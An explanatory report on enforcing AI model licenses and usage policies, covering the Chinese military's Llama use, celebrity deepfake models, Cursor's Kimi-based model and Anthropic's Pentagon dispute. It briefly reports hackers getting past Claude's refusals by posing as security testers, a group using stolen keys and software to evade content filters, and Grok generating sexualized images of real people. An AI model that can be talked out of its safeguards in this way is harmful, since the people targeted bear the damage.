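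Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) brought the paper to wide attention that November. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorized and dismissed the model as outdated, but it could not withdraw a file the researchers already had. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* notes that the paper did not specify what the chatbot was for. There was no evidence that the army had put it into service. The case therefore clearly shows a breach of the license, but it is only weak evidence of harm.

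Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* quotes William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, who told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out because leading Chinese and American scientists work together so closely. A stricter license would not change that collaboration.

A few days after the report, Meta announced that US defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and later extended this permission to some allied governments. Meta had to make an exception because lawyers at companies such as Lockheed Martin would have objected to breaking the ban. The ban had therefore probably restrained American contractors more than Chinese military researchers.

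### Deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face

People who want fake pictures of a particular person usually adapt a general image model. They often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file. The training can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home graphics card.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that by the end of 2024, uploaders had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub for image models. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times, and one user had uploaded 975 of them. Some depicted little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

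The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer image model from Black Forest Labs. They found just over 2,000 that were meant to depict real people, and 96% of these depicted women.

| Hub and base model | Models checked | Made to depict real people |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Hugging Face, Flux | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) |
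| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Civitai, Flux | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

The percentages for the two hubs are not fully comparable, because the researchers counted only LoRA add-ons on Civitai and used different download thresholds on each site. They chose not to generate pictures for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many people used these models for pornography. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but few used more explicit tags, perhaps to avoid removal.

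Stable Diffusion's license forbids using the model to harass people, and the license for the main downloadable version of Flux forbids uses that violate other people's rights. A fake nude made without consent would probably break both licenses, but an innocent picture of an actor might not. Hawkins and colleagues examined the hubs' rules rather than these licenses. Thousands of people openly published models of real people under their own usernames, and neither Stable Diffusion's developer nor Flux's appears to have sued any of them.

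The hubs also had their own rules. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represented, but the researchers found no mention of consent on any model page they examined. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by advertising the model with a clothed picture.

Civitai enforced its ban on realistic depictions of children much more strictly. Hawkins and colleagues found no models that broke it, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material. Civitai could evidently enforce a rule when it chose to. But people who make illegal models have strong reasons to share them privately, so finding none on Civitai doesn't show that they were rare.

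### San Francisco's suit against nudification websites

Many victims of fake nudes have never heard of Civitai, because the people targeting them use websites that need no technical skill. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 sites that "undress" women and girls in uploaded photographs. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The city said the operators used modified versions of open models, including Stable Diffusion.

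The city relied on California's unfair business practices law and on laws against intimate images and child sexual abuse material. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving Californians, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites. The developers of the underlying models took no part in the case.

Chiu's office had public money, lawyers and a clear mandate, but it still had to find the operators. A site can also return under a new name and load the same weights. The suit made a commercial service harder to run but did not affect anyone who used the models at home.

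### Cursor's missing credit

On March 19, 2026, Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The license for the earlier Kimi K2, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, adds one requirement to the MIT license. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the newer model's license has the same thresholds. Cursor had said in November 2025 that it was earning more than $1 billion a year, or over $80 million a month.

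A developer who calls himself Fynn linked Cursor's Composer 2 to Moonshot's Kimi within hours. He routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and saw a model name that contained "kimi-k2p5". VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that 2.6 million people viewed his post and that a Cursor vice president confirmed the connection within hours. A Cursor co-founder called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

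On March 20 Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). If that partnership had its own terms, Cursor may never have been required to include a label in its product. The companies did not publish the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor broke a license or only left out something its customers wanted to know.

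Exposure led to an admission from Cursor in less than a day, whereas the lawsuits over source code took weeks at best and sometimes more than a decade. Cursor also said it would name the base model next time. But neither VentureBeat nor eWeek reports that it added the name to its interface, which the public license requires.

A similar exposure in 2024 had a stronger result. A group of Stanford students apologized and withdrew their model, Llama3-V, after other developers showed that it closely matched MiniCPM, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Llama3-V could even read ancient characters on bamboo strips, a skill that MiniCPM had learned from unpublished data.

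Publicity worked in both cases because the people responsible had reputations to protect and the accusation was easy to check. An anonymous harasser has no reputation with customers or professors to lose. Fynn was also lucky that his method worked, since Cursor's previous model had blocked it and Cursor soon blocked it again. Moonshot benefited from the attention because a leading American company had chosen its model, but a developer whose model was used to harass people might prefer that nobody learned of the connection.

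### Gated downloads and removed models

Model hubs can restrict access without a lawsuit. On Hugging Face, Meta requires users to share their contact details and accept its terms before downloading Llama. But Meta's license lets recipients redistribute the model with the license attached, and groups such as Nous Research have posted copies that can be downloaded without these steps. Someone whom Meta turned away could download one of these copies, so the steps mainly give Meta a record of users who were willing to identify themselves.

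In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for racist abuse, and published it on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled downloads after researchers objected, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies stayed available elsewhere.

Users restore deleted models even faster when the models are popular. In August 2024 Runway, the company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face without giving a public reason. Users posted a copy, as the license allowed. Within months, Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than three million monthly downloads of the model.

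Civitai's removal of models of real people is the most informative case, because outsiders could follow some of the files. In May 2025 the company that handled Civitai's card payments cut it off over its sexual content. Within days, Civitai banned all models of real people, which it had tolerated for two and a half years. It said that potential new payment partners required the change, and also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act.

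In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. They organized the work on Discord and gave many of the files uninformative names, while a separate website helped people find them. A few months earlier, Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 models of real people in their Hugging Face sample, which excluded rarely used models.

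The 5,000 copies equal about 15% of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai at the end of 2024. Others probably survived on private disks and in places nobody searched, so the share that disappeared is unknown. The ban made the surviving models less convenient to find, since users could no longer search for a name on Civitai and see example pictures. It also ended the payments some uploaders received there, but users had tipped the makers of "Celebrity" models only about $1,500 in total, so money was probably not the main reason people made them.

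### Account bans and stolen keys

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its hosted programming tool to attack about thirty organizations. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and warned victims, but a few intrusions had already succeeded. The hackers had got around the model's refusals by claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defenses.

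Banned users can open new accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said they had used the answers to improve their own models, which its terms forbid. Account bans made the collection more expensive and complicated but did not prevent it.

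Some people break into hosted models with stolen credentials. In December 2024 Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unnamed people for using stolen customer keys to reach its hosted version of OpenAI's models. The group had written software for getting around the content filters, and it sold access to others. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the people, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that members of the group had made fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

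Microsoft's terms banned such pictures, but it sued largely over the stolen keys and the break-in, where the law is much clearer. Microsoft also had records of what the group did on Microsoft's servers. Denuvo had no such records of voices38, the game cracker it was still trying to identify in late 2026.

Control over the servers doesn't help if the provider is slow to use it. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, asked it to undress women in photographs posted on X. xAI's policy forbade pornographic depictions of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized pictures in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations. In mid-January X announced that it would block edits that put real people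 in revealing clothing, which xAI could have done from the beginning.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

The best-documented dispute over a use restriction began when a customer asked to have it removed. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they used versions called Claude Gov, accessed through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

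Anthropic had almost no technical means of enforcing these two limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit" and finds that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov scored users' requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything. Anthropic could therefore monitor the hosted model little better than a downloaded one.

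In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing law.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and said the Pentagon had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the limits.

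Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to its knowledge, the two limits had not affected a single government mission. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

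### Two courts on the designation

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. The government appealed, and in April the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). In her final decision on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, denied the company a fair process and exceeded its powers under the first law. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor.

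The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the second law and reached the opposite result on September 25. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of the three judges found the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the company's retaliation claim. They accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

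That concern applies more to refusals trained into a model than to a ban written only in a contract, which could not have switched anything off. In the one example in the record, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Lin noted that the government had backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after deployment.

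On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. The court had apparently not decided on the request by early December, so the designation under the second law still stood.

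Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic could have enforced its usage policy, but the Pentagon's behavior suggests that written terms can matter to a large institution even when nobody can check compliance. The Pentagon could have signed the contract and broken the two limits with little risk that Anthropic would find out. Instead, it spent months trying to change the wording. Hegseth may also have objected to the principle of a supplier setting limits, whatever the Pentagon planned to do.

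The restriction was costly for Anthropic, which says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation. It is much less clear that the restriction made Americans safer from surveillance, because the Pentagon can use other companies' models. A smaller developer might have given in, since few others have as much money for lawyers. Even Anthropic was soon in another dispute with the government, over the June 2026 export order.

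### The missing lawsuit over released weights

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have sued anyone for using released weights in a forbidden way. Henderson and Lemley knew of no such suit in 2024. Since then, developers have released many more models, and people have reported many more abuses.

In June 2025, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, a group of apps that make fake nudes, because it kept buying advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in breach of Meta's advertising rules. The complaint did not depend on which model the apps used. Like Microsoft, Meta sued over misuse of its own service, where it had records of what the defendant had done.

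### How breaches come to light

Most of the breaches involving released weights became public because the people responsible did little to hide them. The ChatBIT researchers named Llama in a published paper, Civitai's users tagged their own models, and Cursor's software sent requests with "kimi" in the model name. An army laboratory that published nothing, or a harasser who kept a model on a private disk, would not appear in this record. Journalists also have more reason to write about Meta and the Chinese army than about an obscure model and an unknown user.

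Reports about hosted models have a different bias, because providers write many of them. Anthropic can describe the hackers it caught but not those it missed, and it decides which cases to publish. A company that detects more abuse may look worse than one that never checks. The Grok case became public without the provider's help only because users posted the pictures publicly on X.

Compliance is even harder to observe. If a defense contractor's lawyers rejected Llama in 2023, or a student read the terms and dropped a plan for a face-swapping app, no journalist would have heard about it. Nobody knows how many people used these models within the rules, so we cannot calculate a violation rate for released or hosted models from the reported cases.
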